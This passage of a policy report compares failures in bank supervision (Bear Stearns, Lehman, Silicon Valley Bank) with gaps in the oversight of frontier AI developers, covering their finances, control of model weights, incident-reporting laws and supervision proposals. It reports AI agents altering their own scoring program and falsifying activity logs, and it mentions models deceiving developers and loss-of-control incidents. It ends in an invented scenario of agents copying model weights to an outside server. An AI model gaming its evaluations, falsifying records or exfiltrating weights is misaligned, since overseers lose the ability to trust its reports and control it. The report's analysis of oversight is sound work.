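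| August 2022 | The bank's own test shows it about $18 billion short of cash over 30 days | Lower its liquidity rating from "strong" to "satisfactory" |
| October 2022 | The bank has changed its assumptions, reducing the cash it needs in the test by about $13 billion | Plan to check the changes in 2023 |
| December 2022 | Clients have withdrawn a net $49 billion during the year | Warn senior Fed officials that liquidity is the bank's greatest exposure in a recession |
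| Early 2023 | The bank has 31 unresolved supervisory findings | Continue drafting an enforcement agreement |

The August downgrade was the first since at least 2017. It also lowered the bank's rating for management to "less than satisfactory." The supervisors spent more than seven months preparing the enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

The stress test shortfall was the clearest missed opportunity. The bank had enough securities to cover the 30-day outflows but had not arranged ways to turn them into cash quickly, so bank managers and supervisors called the shortfall "operational." The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* concluded that the bank had apparently broken a liquidity rule and that supervisors should have ordered it to raise cash immediately. Lehman had also counted on measures that might not work in a crisis, but with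 Silicon Valley Bank the Fed had the power to object.

The supervisors waited partly because the bank's growth had moved it to a new team in 2021, and that team was reluctant to overturn a good rating that colleagues had given only months earlier. Staff also described pressure from senior officials to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In practice, supervisors usually needed agreement from staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington before changing a rating.

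Some of their measures were misleading too. One common measure treated most deposits as stable funding, although Silicon Valley Bank's deposits came from a small network of customers who could all withdraw their money at once. The SEC had placed similar trust in repo lenders. But the bank's own stress test had shown a shortage of cash, so misleading measures cannot fully explain the delay.

On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and wanted to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, but California's banking regulator closed the bank that morning. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, the actual and expected withdrawals together came to about 85 percent of deposits. In 2008, Washington Mutual's customers had withdrawn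 $19 billion over 16 days.

### Would stricter rules have saved it?

Silicon Valley Bank did not have to meet the liquidity coverage ratio. Congress had relaxed the rules for banks of its size in 2018, and the Fed had relaxed its own rules the following year. The Federal Reserve reviewers used the bank's monthly FR 2052a filings to calculate what its ratio would have been. In February 2023, the bank would have passed a reduced version of the requirement at 102.5 percent but failed the full version at 82.6 percent, a shortfall of about $14 billion.

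These figures imply that the full rule assumed net outflows of about $80 billion over 30 days, but the bank faced about $140 billion in two days. Even with the extra $14 billion, it would probably have failed once the run began. A stricter rule might still have helped before the run, because the bank would have had to publish its ratio every quarter and might have managed its cash differently.

The Fed was also poorly prepared to lend to the bank. Silicon Valley Bank had pledged little collateral to the Fed and could not move its securities there quickly, and during 2022 it had not tested its ability to borrow. Bear Stearns's mortgage securities had been hard to value overnight, but many of Silicon Valley Bank's securities were government-backed and much easier to value. This time the lender's problem was mostly poor preparation, which its supervisors could have noticed. They had criticized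 the bank's emergency funding plan 16 months earlier. The reviewers doubted that better preparation would have saved the bank, but thought it could have made the failure more orderly.

Two days after Silicon Valley Bank's closure, the Fed used Section 13(3) to set up a lending program for banks in general. The program had the Treasury's approval and complied with the limits Congress had set in 2010.

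### How far the comparison goes

The case is strong evidence that access and authority are not enough. The Fed had a legal right to the data, a team that followed the bank closely, the power to demand changes and money to lend, but its supervisors still acted too slowly. Other investigators broadly agreed. GAO found that regulators had not escalated their actions in time, and the Fed's inspector general found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). The Federal Reserve reviewers also cited an earlier study of 35 bank failures between 2009 and 2011, which found that many examiners saw serious risks but did not force banks to act in time.

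Studies of failures cannot show how often access works, because they leave out banks that fixed a problem after a supervisor noticed it. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that access is useless. The largest banks, which file FR 2052a daily, survived March 2023, but this is weak evidence that access works, because they were also bigger and had more varied customers.

The two firms also failed for different reasons. Bear Stearns depended on overnight repo, while Silicon Valley Bank depended on deposits that had seemed stable for years. Silicon Valley Bank's losses came from rising interest rates and were visible in its accounts. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the Fed would have acted on Bear Stearns's funding data in 2007, when the Fed might have understood the repo market better than the SEC did. The reviewers also did not examine the Fed's response after March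 8, so their work is more useful for understanding slow supervision than lending in a crisis.

### What officials still cannot see

The new reports cover banks much better than they cover other lenders and investors. Fed economists Barth, Beltran and colleagues (2025) found in *The Cross-Border Trail of the Treasury Basis Trade* that an official survey had missed a surge in Treasury securities held by hedge funds based in the Cayman Islands. According to Hedgeweek's *Basis trades obscure hedge fund holdings of $1.4tn in US Treasuries*, the economists put these holdings at $1.85 trillion at the end of 2024, while official figures showed $423 billion. Many of the funds were borrowing through repo to buy Treasuries and selling futures, which are contracts to deliver Treasuries later, to profit from small price differences.

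The economists could measure this gap because large hedge funds also report their exposures to the SEC. But the Office of Financial Research's *Hedge Funds’ Cash Treasury Holdings Reach $2 Trillion* (2026) had to estimate hedge funds' Treasury holdings by subtracting their futures from their total exposure.

The best-documented gap in 2026 is in private credit, where investment funds and similar companies lend directly to businesses. EconoTimes' *US private credit vehicles grow to $1.9 trillion in assets, Fed says* (2026) reports that these lenders' assets grew from about $240 billion in 2012 to $1.9 trillion at the end of 2025. Many of the funds lock up investors' money for years, so they are less exposed to a sudden run than Bear Stearns was. But some borrow from banks, and losses could spread through those loans.

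In April 2026, the Fed asked large banks for details of their exposure to private credit firms (Johnson, Lim and colleagues, 2026, *Fed seeks details on U.S. banks' exposure to private credit firms*). The Fed has clear authority over the banks, but their answers cover only their own dealings with those firms. At a House hearing in June, a congressman asked whether the request was an admission that the Fed could not see enough. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, acknowledged "a number of opacities" between the banks' involvement and where the money ended up, according to Banking Dive.

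Fed governor Lisa Cook said on October 1 that private credit did not seem to pose additional risks to the financial system for now, but that more information was needed (Volkova 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). She may be right, but it is hard to be confident that a market is safe without basic facts about it.

The New York and Dallas Feds surveyed private credit lenders in November 2026. The Dallas Fed gave "limited visibility" into new lending as a reason for the survey, and expects to publish the results in early 2027 and repeat the survey every quarter. But participation is voluntary (New York Fed 2026), and a lender in trouble has good reason not to answer. The survey also mainly covers the supply of credit and lending standards, so the Fed probably could not use it to identify a lender that was about to run out of cash.

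## Who might have to step in when an AI developer fails, and what they can see

The Fed can at least survey private credit lenders, but no American agency supervises the finances of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Such a company could run out of cash, or stay open but lose the staff it needs to protect its models from theft. One of its models could also do serious damage that the company cannot stop. One failure may lead to another, since a company that cannot pay its bills may also stop paying its security staff. But different public bodies would have to respond to each, with different powers and information.

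### Money for a developer that cannot pay its bills

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in autumn 2026 because it planned to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Its revenue from July to September was $17 billion. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion of liquidity, including cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the $895.4 billion excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of computing payments.

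The danger depends on when the payments are due. The table shows how long the $146.6 billion would last if Anthropic paid the $895.4 billion in equal yearly amounts and had no other costs. The schedules and revenue figures are illustrative.

| Payment schedule | Revenue stays at $68 billion a year | Revenue doubles to $136 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Five years ($179 billion a year) | 1.3 years | 3.4 years |
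| Ten years ($90 billion a year) | 6.8 years | No shortfall |

The figure of $68 billion a year is based on third-quarter revenue. It is probably too low, because revenue grew by about 47 percent in that quarter. But the table leaves out salaries and everything else the company pays for. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the quarter, slightly more than its revenue.

The company blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity bought under long-term ones. It plans to switch to long-term contracts, which should make each unit of computing cheaper but will make it harder to cut spending if customers leave or prices fall. Price cuts and discounts already reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

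If a developer did run short of cash, the 2010 limits on Section 13(3) would stop the Fed from lending to it alone. But the Fed can still set up a broad lending program, and that program can include nonfinancial firms. In 2020, the Fed bought corporate bonds and financed loans to ordinary businesses, and the Treasury used money from Congress to cover losses. A similar program could help AI developers if many companies lost access to credit at once. The Fed would still need good collateral, and a developer's main assets are hard to lend against because a model may lose much of its value when a competitor releases a better one.

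Congress could vote money for a single company. The administration may also be able to fund one indirectly. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, using money Congress had already approved for other purposes. It could also pay a developer in advance for services the government uses.

The public dispute about such help began in November 2025. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to finance AI chips. She wrote later that day that OpenAI was not seeking one. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the United States had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would replace it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions. He put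 OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

Sacks's argument is strong if one company fails because of its own mistakes, but weaker if investors lose faith in the whole industry, because the surviving developers would be short of money too. Replacing a supplier also takes time. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that the Department of War agreed in May 2026 to put the systems of eight AI companies on its classified networks. With eight suppliers, the military does not depend on any one company, but it would still have a reason to keep a failing one running until it could switch.

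Neither side's statements bind a future government. A government can easily promise not to rescue anyone while money is plentiful, and a company that says it doesn't want help may change its mind when it needs some.

A lender's best source of information about a developer's cash would be its published accounts. A listed company files these with the SEC, usually within 45 days of the end of each quarter, and must report certain events, such as bankruptcy, within four business days. A private company need not publish accounts. The Fed can ask banks about their loans to developers, but the answers would leave out money from investment funds, suppliers and shareholders. The Financial Stability Oversight Council cannot fill the gap by placing a developer under Fed supervision, because it can do this only to financial companies.

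This is still more than the public knew about Bear Stearns's daily cash. A developer also has more time than Bear Stearns did. Most of its commitments presumably fall due over years, so officials would probably have months to prepare. But they would need a schedule of those payments, and no agency has a standing duty to collect one.

### Control of a failing company's models

A developer's most sensitive asset is its model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the safeguards the developer built around it. If the developer failed, somebody would have to keep the weights secure while creditors argued over who owned them.

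The first public body involved would probably be a bankruptcy court. AI developers have no equivalent of the special procedure for failing banks. In an American reorganization, the company's managers usually stay in charge under the court's supervision. The court must approve any sale of major assets, and its main concern is what creditors will receive. The president can block a foreign buyer on national security grounds after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. If the highest bidder were an American company with poor security, no agency would have clear power to block the sale.

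The federal government does have a channel for seeing new models. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. It works in three steps:

1. The developer asks whether a model is a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking abilities.
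2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The two sides choose which partners get the model early.

This access is designed for checking a new product. The timetable starts from a planned release, so a developer could use a powerful model internally for months before the framework applied. The order also includes no questions about developers' finances or how they protect their weights. Officials may have added such questions when they finished the framework in August, but outsiders cannot check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published the framework. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with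 other governments.

People disagree about how voluntary the system is. The order expressly rules out using it to create mandatory licensing. An analysis in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required licenses anyway, because the order does not rely on a statute, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. The First Amendment may be another obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that it probably does not protect model weights, but that restricting the open release of a model would be a "prior restraint," a limit on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow.

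In practice, developers have done much of what the government wanted:

- In June 2026, the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode "chaotic."
- Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to users vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted under pressure and objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default."
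- In July, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate who could use new models. A White House official replied that it did not approve releases, according to a repost of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's AI framework voluntary "in name only." This seems about right for financially healthy companies. A developer that sells to the government and expects to keep dealing with it for years has little reason to sue. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces." A bankrupt company may care less about the government's goodwill, and its creditors may not care at all, so the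 government could have the least influence when it most needs control of the weights.

### The federal testing body

The agency with the most relevant technical staff is a small center in the Commerce Department. It began under President Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the center's first formal testing agreements, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements are voluntary, and the center cannot demand access to a model, make a developer fix a problem or stop a release.

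ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from November, reports that the center's director was dismissed within days of his appointment in April and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute now runs both. The center has stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials said the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

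Critics fear this will let politics influence the findings. Others think it could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen. Closer contact with the White House might speed up a rescuer's decision in an emergency, but it would not be worth it if staff became reluctant to report unwelcome results.

The center receives $10 million a year. Assuming for illustration that one evaluator costs $250,000 a year with equipment and support, the whole budget would pay for 40 people, or fewer than seven for each of the six companies that have signed the administration's latest safety accord.

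Britain spends about eight times as much on its counterpart, the AI Security Institute, but this funding does not guarantee the institute access to American models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government review new models before British testers saw them. The British government could therefore face an emergency involving a model that its experts had not yet been allowed to test.

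### Emergency response to a dangerous system

Suppose a model breaks into outside computers and its developer cannot stop it. The developer would normally respond first, by shutting down the servers it controls. If the model were running on cloud companies' servers, those companies would have to help. No federal agency has a clear general power to order a developer or a cloud company to switch off a model because it is dangerous.

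Several agencies have part of the job. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies about their own systems, but not to a private developer. Executive Order 14409 tells the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This helps against a criminal with an AI tool, but fits poorly when nobody intended the attack. The order also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws with industry. The clearinghouse could help victims repair their systems, but it would have no control over the model.

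Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, leads the Super Intelligence Force, a White House coordinating body. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The article names no members from the Fed or the Treasury.

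*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. The task force commissioned a study of three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability." The list does not include a developer's financial failure, although that could make the other problems harder to handle.

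### What developers must report to the states

State laws create the main legal duties to report dangerous incidents. All three of the laws below are aimed mainly at large frontier developers.

| Law | What the state or an auditor receives | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents, sent to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| California, SB 53 | Reports of incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury, sent to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
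| California, SB 53 | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, sent to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| New York, RAISE Act | Reports of safety incidents, sent to the state | 72 hours, from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Access for independent auditors | Yearly, from 2028 |

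If a developer discovered a reportable incident on March 1, 2027, it would have to notify New York by March 4 but could wait until March 16 to notify California. New York is setting up an office for large AI developers inside its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The department may therefore see both a developer's safety incidents and some of the financial firms that do business with that developer.

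California's rule on internal models matters because developers often use their strongest systems for months before releasing them, or never release them. The Office of Emergency Services receives a summary of the developer's own risk assessment, not the model or the full test results. An emergency official could learn from the summary that the developer considers a risk serious, but would have trouble checking a reassuring one.

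SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident leaves further gaps. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the developer is the first to judge. The law does not clearly require a developer to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, even though such a theft may be what a security agency most wants to know about.

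California may pass incident reports to the federal government but does not have to, so a warning that Washington needs could stay with the state. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* describes a proposal in Congress that would address part of this problem. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident.

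Advocates doubt that companies volunteer enough information. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other groups complained that developers had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models." The groups were lobbying for binding rules and listed no concealed incidents, so their letter is weak evidence of how much remains hidden. But the gaps in the reporting rules make the complaint plausible.

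The European Union has more formal power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine developers that refuse. Developers that follow the accompanying code of practice also promise to submit a first report within five days of a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. An American official who wanted early notice of a theft would find this rule more useful than California's.

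### New promises and proposed laws

The newest federal arrangement is again voluntary. On December 3, 2026, the White House published deadlines it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By December 31, each company is to have an internal team monitoring model safety, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By January 31, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and to aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

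These dates improve on the companies' September accord, which had none. But the auditors have no deadline to finish, and a company can hire one well before anyone learns anything from the audit. In November, the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would replace promises with legal requirements. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

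| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approve or refuse each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block models and limit how fast capabilities grow |

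The SAFE AI Act would give a rescuer the most information. Its evaluators would test models before a developer used them internally and again before release, so the government would no longer depend on a company's summary of its own assessment. Evaluators who worked at a company every day might also notice departing security staff or weak controls that an outside tester would miss, though they could come to see things the company's way, as supervisors sometimes do. But they would be evaluating models, and nothing in the comparison suggests that any of the three proposals would give the regulator a developer's payment schedule.

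The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which Hashim and colleagues think could in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. They see the bill's timetable as its biggest problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if the bill became law in January 2027. Until then, the secretary could have the power to stop a model but no evaluators in place to advise on whether to use that power.

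None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is still a draft with one Republican backer, and any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. But politicians' positions have been changing. When members of Congress introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, they wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

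Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill as an alternative for Congress, and the draft leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

The table sets out the position in early December 2026, before any of these proposals becomes law.

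| Problem | Probable rescuer | Legal power | Data it receives | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer runs out of cash | Congress, with the Treasury | Vote money for the company | Published accounts, if the company is listed | Usually up to 45 days after each quarter |
| Many companies lose access to credit | The Fed, with the Treasury's approval | Lend through a broad program to solvent borrowers | Published accounts and banks' reports of their own loans | Varies; no regular report on developers |
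| A failing developer cannot protect its models | A bankruptcy court; the president if the buyer is foreign | Approve or reject a sale; block a foreign purchase | Court filings; the NSA and other agencies may already have tested the model | Voluntary access starts up to 30 days before release to partners, or never for an internal model |
| A dangerous system, federal response | The White House task force, with security and law enforcement agencies | Coordinate, investigate and prosecute; no clear general power to halt a model | Voluntary tests and whatever companies or states pass on | No general deadline |
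| A dangerous system, California's response | Office of Emergency Services, with police and other agencies | Receive reports and coordinate emergency services | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | 15 days for most incidents; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; about three months for summaries |
| A dangerous system, New York's response | State emergency agencies, informed by the new AI office | Receive reports and coordinate emergency services | Incident reports | 72 hours, from January 1, 2027 |

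## What the 2008 case implies for AI oversight, and where it does not fit

In March 2008, the Fed could at least ask the SEC how much cash Bear Stearns had. In most AI emergencies, the likely rescuer would have no standing right to the developer's data and no supervisor to ask. Several writers want to fill this gap by borrowing from bank supervision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Which practices to borrow depends on what went wrong in 2008, because each explanation of the failure implies a different remedy.

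### A right to data before the emergency

If the Fed failed because it had no right to Bear Stearns's figures, the law should give any agency that might have to rescue a company access to that company's data before a crisis. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, suggests how this could work for AI. The law would bar companies from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they accepted a government supervisor, who could read internal documents, interview staff, observe meetings and delay a release.

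The SEC offered investment banks a similar bargain, but a firm that left the CSE program could return to the standard capital rule and keep trading. Under Wills's plan, a developer that left would have to stop training its largest models, so its supervisor would have much less reason to fear that it would leave.

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists what a supervisor might collect, including records of a model's reasoning, logs of its outputs and access to versions without the usual safeguards. It leaves out training algorithms, which are commercially sensitive and would probably be of little interest to a supervisor. The listed items all concern safety, but anyone rescuing an AI company would also need to know when its large payments fall due and who can access the model weights.

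In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner suggests assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, because companies use models internally before release and a test just before release is likely to be rushed. Quarterly assessments would be too slow to catch an incident as it happens, but they would give officials a recent description of the model when an incident began. The Fed had nothing comparable for Bear Stearns's mortgage securities.

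The 2008 memorandum left each agency to request the information it wanted, so a supervisor could hold useful data that a rescuer never received. An AI law should therefore require the supervisor to pass on certain facts without a request. States could start sharing information sooner. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that they exchange confidential AI reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

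For now, officials improvise. On April 7, 2026, the Treasury secretary and the Fed chair privately briefed the heads of five large banks on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Anthropic had chosen to cooperate with the government, but a developer in trouble might not.

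### Protecting the models without rescuing the company

The Fed may also have avoided close involvement with investment banks because it did not want to seem to guarantee them. An AI agency could hesitate for the same reason. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts six tools from the Basel bank standards and would place stricter requirements on developers designated "systemically important." Lenders could take that label as a promise of public money. Mehta discusses seven ways the plan could fail but does not include an implied guarantee among them.

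The government could reduce this risk by announcing in advance what it would pay for. For example, it could promise to fund a failing developer's security staff until a court decided who would control the weights, but not to cover the losses of shareholders or lenders. If the staff were 200 people who cost $400,000 a year each, 90 days of funding would cost about $20 million. No lender would count on a sum that small to get its money back. Mehta also proposes an AI version of the "living will," a bank's plan for its own failure. The AI version would explain how to shut down dangerous models safely, and it could include this funding arrangement.

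The promise would be harder to keep if hospitals or the military needed the company's models to stay online, so officials would have to know in advance who depended on the company. The Fed never properly established this for Lehman Brothers.

Supervision can also make a product seem safe. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar at the University of Wyoming, raises this concern in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a CNBC story. She thinks AI executives seem to want someone to watch them and then tell the public that all is well. Evaluators could publish a list of what they did not check, but most customers would probably never read it.

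### Warnings that require a response

The supervisors of Lehman and Silicon Valley Bank had clear warnings and waited to act. Amodei's evaluators would have less power. Hill points out that bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, while the evaluators could only investigate and report. Albert Ziegler, who tests unreleased models at the security company XBOW, told CNBC that testers like him have no veto. They can make sure a developer knows about a risk before it decides to release a model.

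*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that bank supervision depends on three things missing from Amodei's plan: supervisors who are not paid by the firm they supervise, a known series of increasingly serious steps, and the power to halt a firm's activities. It proposes an outside supervisor who can halt very large training runs, releases of very capable models, and the use of AI agents outside a closed test environment. Developers would first grant these powers by contract, and a law would later make them permanent.

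Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that voluntary monitoring can work, because banks accept supervisors only when governments require them. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a counterexample from before the United States had a central bank. The New York clearing house, a private association, examined its member banks and suspended or expelled those that failed. But expulsion was a serious punishment, so the example also supports Karpf's view that monitoring needs some form of enforcement. Amodei has since asked for legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five elements that an AI safety law should contain.

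Regulators sometimes leave strong legal powers unused. The Swiss regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it used many of its powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A law could therefore state what must happen if an AI company does not resolve a serious warning by a set date.

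The law should also state what happens if the agency itself is late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework in which federal evaluators must test a model before release but cannot block the release. If they miss their deadline, the developer can release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would in effect approve models by missing deadlines. If the developer instead had to wait, understaffing would delay products, which would at least give developers a reason to support a larger budget for the agency.

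Fixed triggers could also lead developers to hide their progress or rush to pass a threshold before the rules tighten, so Mehta would mostly tighten the rules gradually, using recent averages. Acting on a warning should be easier in one respect than it was in 2008, because delaying a model does not make it more dangerous, whereas a forced sale of mortgages could have started a run on Bear Stearns. However, a developer with large payments due might not survive a long delay.

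### The assumption that everyone shares

In its liquidity test, the SEC assumed that repo lenders would keep lending. AI safety tests often rely on a similar assumption, that a model will behave in use as it does when tested. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing altered the program that scored them and falsified their activity logs. A good score is weak evidence of safety if the system can change the score.

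In May 2008, regulators replaced the SEC's assumption that repo lenders would stay with a test in which they left. An AI supervisor could do something similar by ignoring every result that the model might have influenced and asking which protections remain. Separate computers with no internet connection would still count, but the model's record of refusing dangerous requests might not.

Mehta's main risk measure shows how a shared assumption can get into a formula:

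effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1. Reach measures how many people and systems a model could affect. Suppose a model scores 100 on an index of training compute, 0.8 for autonomy and only 0.01 for reach, because its developer keeps it on isolated computers. Its risk score is 100 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.8. If someone steals the model and spreads it widely, its reach might rise to 0.5 and its risk score to 40, fifty times as high. The model looked safe because its first score was calculated as if it would stay isolated.

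Mehta anticipates this problem and would set a minimum reach for very capable models. With a minimum of 0.05, the isolated model would score 4 instead of 0.8. This is better, but somebody still has to choose the minimum, and a developer has an interest in a low one.

A supervisor can also find shared weaknesses by asking the same question at several companies. Bank supervisors made more of these comparisons after 2008, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. For instance, an AI supervisor could notice that the same trick defeats two developers' safeguards, which no developer could easily see alone. The other developers should probably then check for it too.

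### Secrets, cost and candor

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything about its safety work because some details are commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, Anthropic has started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A public agency could use the same arrangement, but it would become a target for spies if it kept copies of model weights. The LessWrong essay suggests that supervisors examine a model's internals at the developer's offices.

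Mehta also worries that the government could use safety reports to pressure companies that have fallen out of favor. The plan would restrict how officials could use the reports and keep model weights and user data out of them. These limits seem especially important when the government is also a large customer.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the biggest companies. In 2014, the Fed assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size at six AI developers would total 90 to 120 people. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. At that salary, the teams would cost $36 million to $48 million a year, several times the budget of the federal testing center but less than 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter. Answering the supervisors' questions would cost the companies more. Hill warns that constant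 supervision can favor large firms over smaller competitors, which is a reason to apply it only to the most capable developers.

The salaries also make capture likely. Karpf expects evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn to apply for jobs at the company eventually. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. (Bernanke himself joined Anthropic's oversight trust in July, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*. His seat gives the Fed no access to the company.)

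Wills's remedies for capture include moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait before they can work for a company they supervised. But new supervisors may hesitate to contradict their predecessors, as Silicon Valley Bank's new supervisors did.

The objection about candor is harder to answer. Companies tell supervisors more when they expect confidentiality. Like the firms the Fed worried about in 2008, an AI developer might hesitate to call an agency that could fine it. One compromise would bar the government from using a company's incident report as evidence against it if the company reported promptly. The government could still punish the conduct behind the report if investigators found other evidence. The rule would make early calls less risky, but some lawyers would still advise waiting.

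### One incident, told twice

The following example is invented. In 2027, a developer is using an unreleased model for its own research. One night, AI agents running on the model start copying its weights to a rented server at a cloud company. The weights take up 2 terabytes and the connection carries 1 gigabit a second, so a full copy takes about 4.4 hours.

In the first version, officials learn about incidents only from reports that companies or victims send afterwards.

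| Hour | What happens | What officials know |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An alert reaches the developer's engineer on duty | Nothing |
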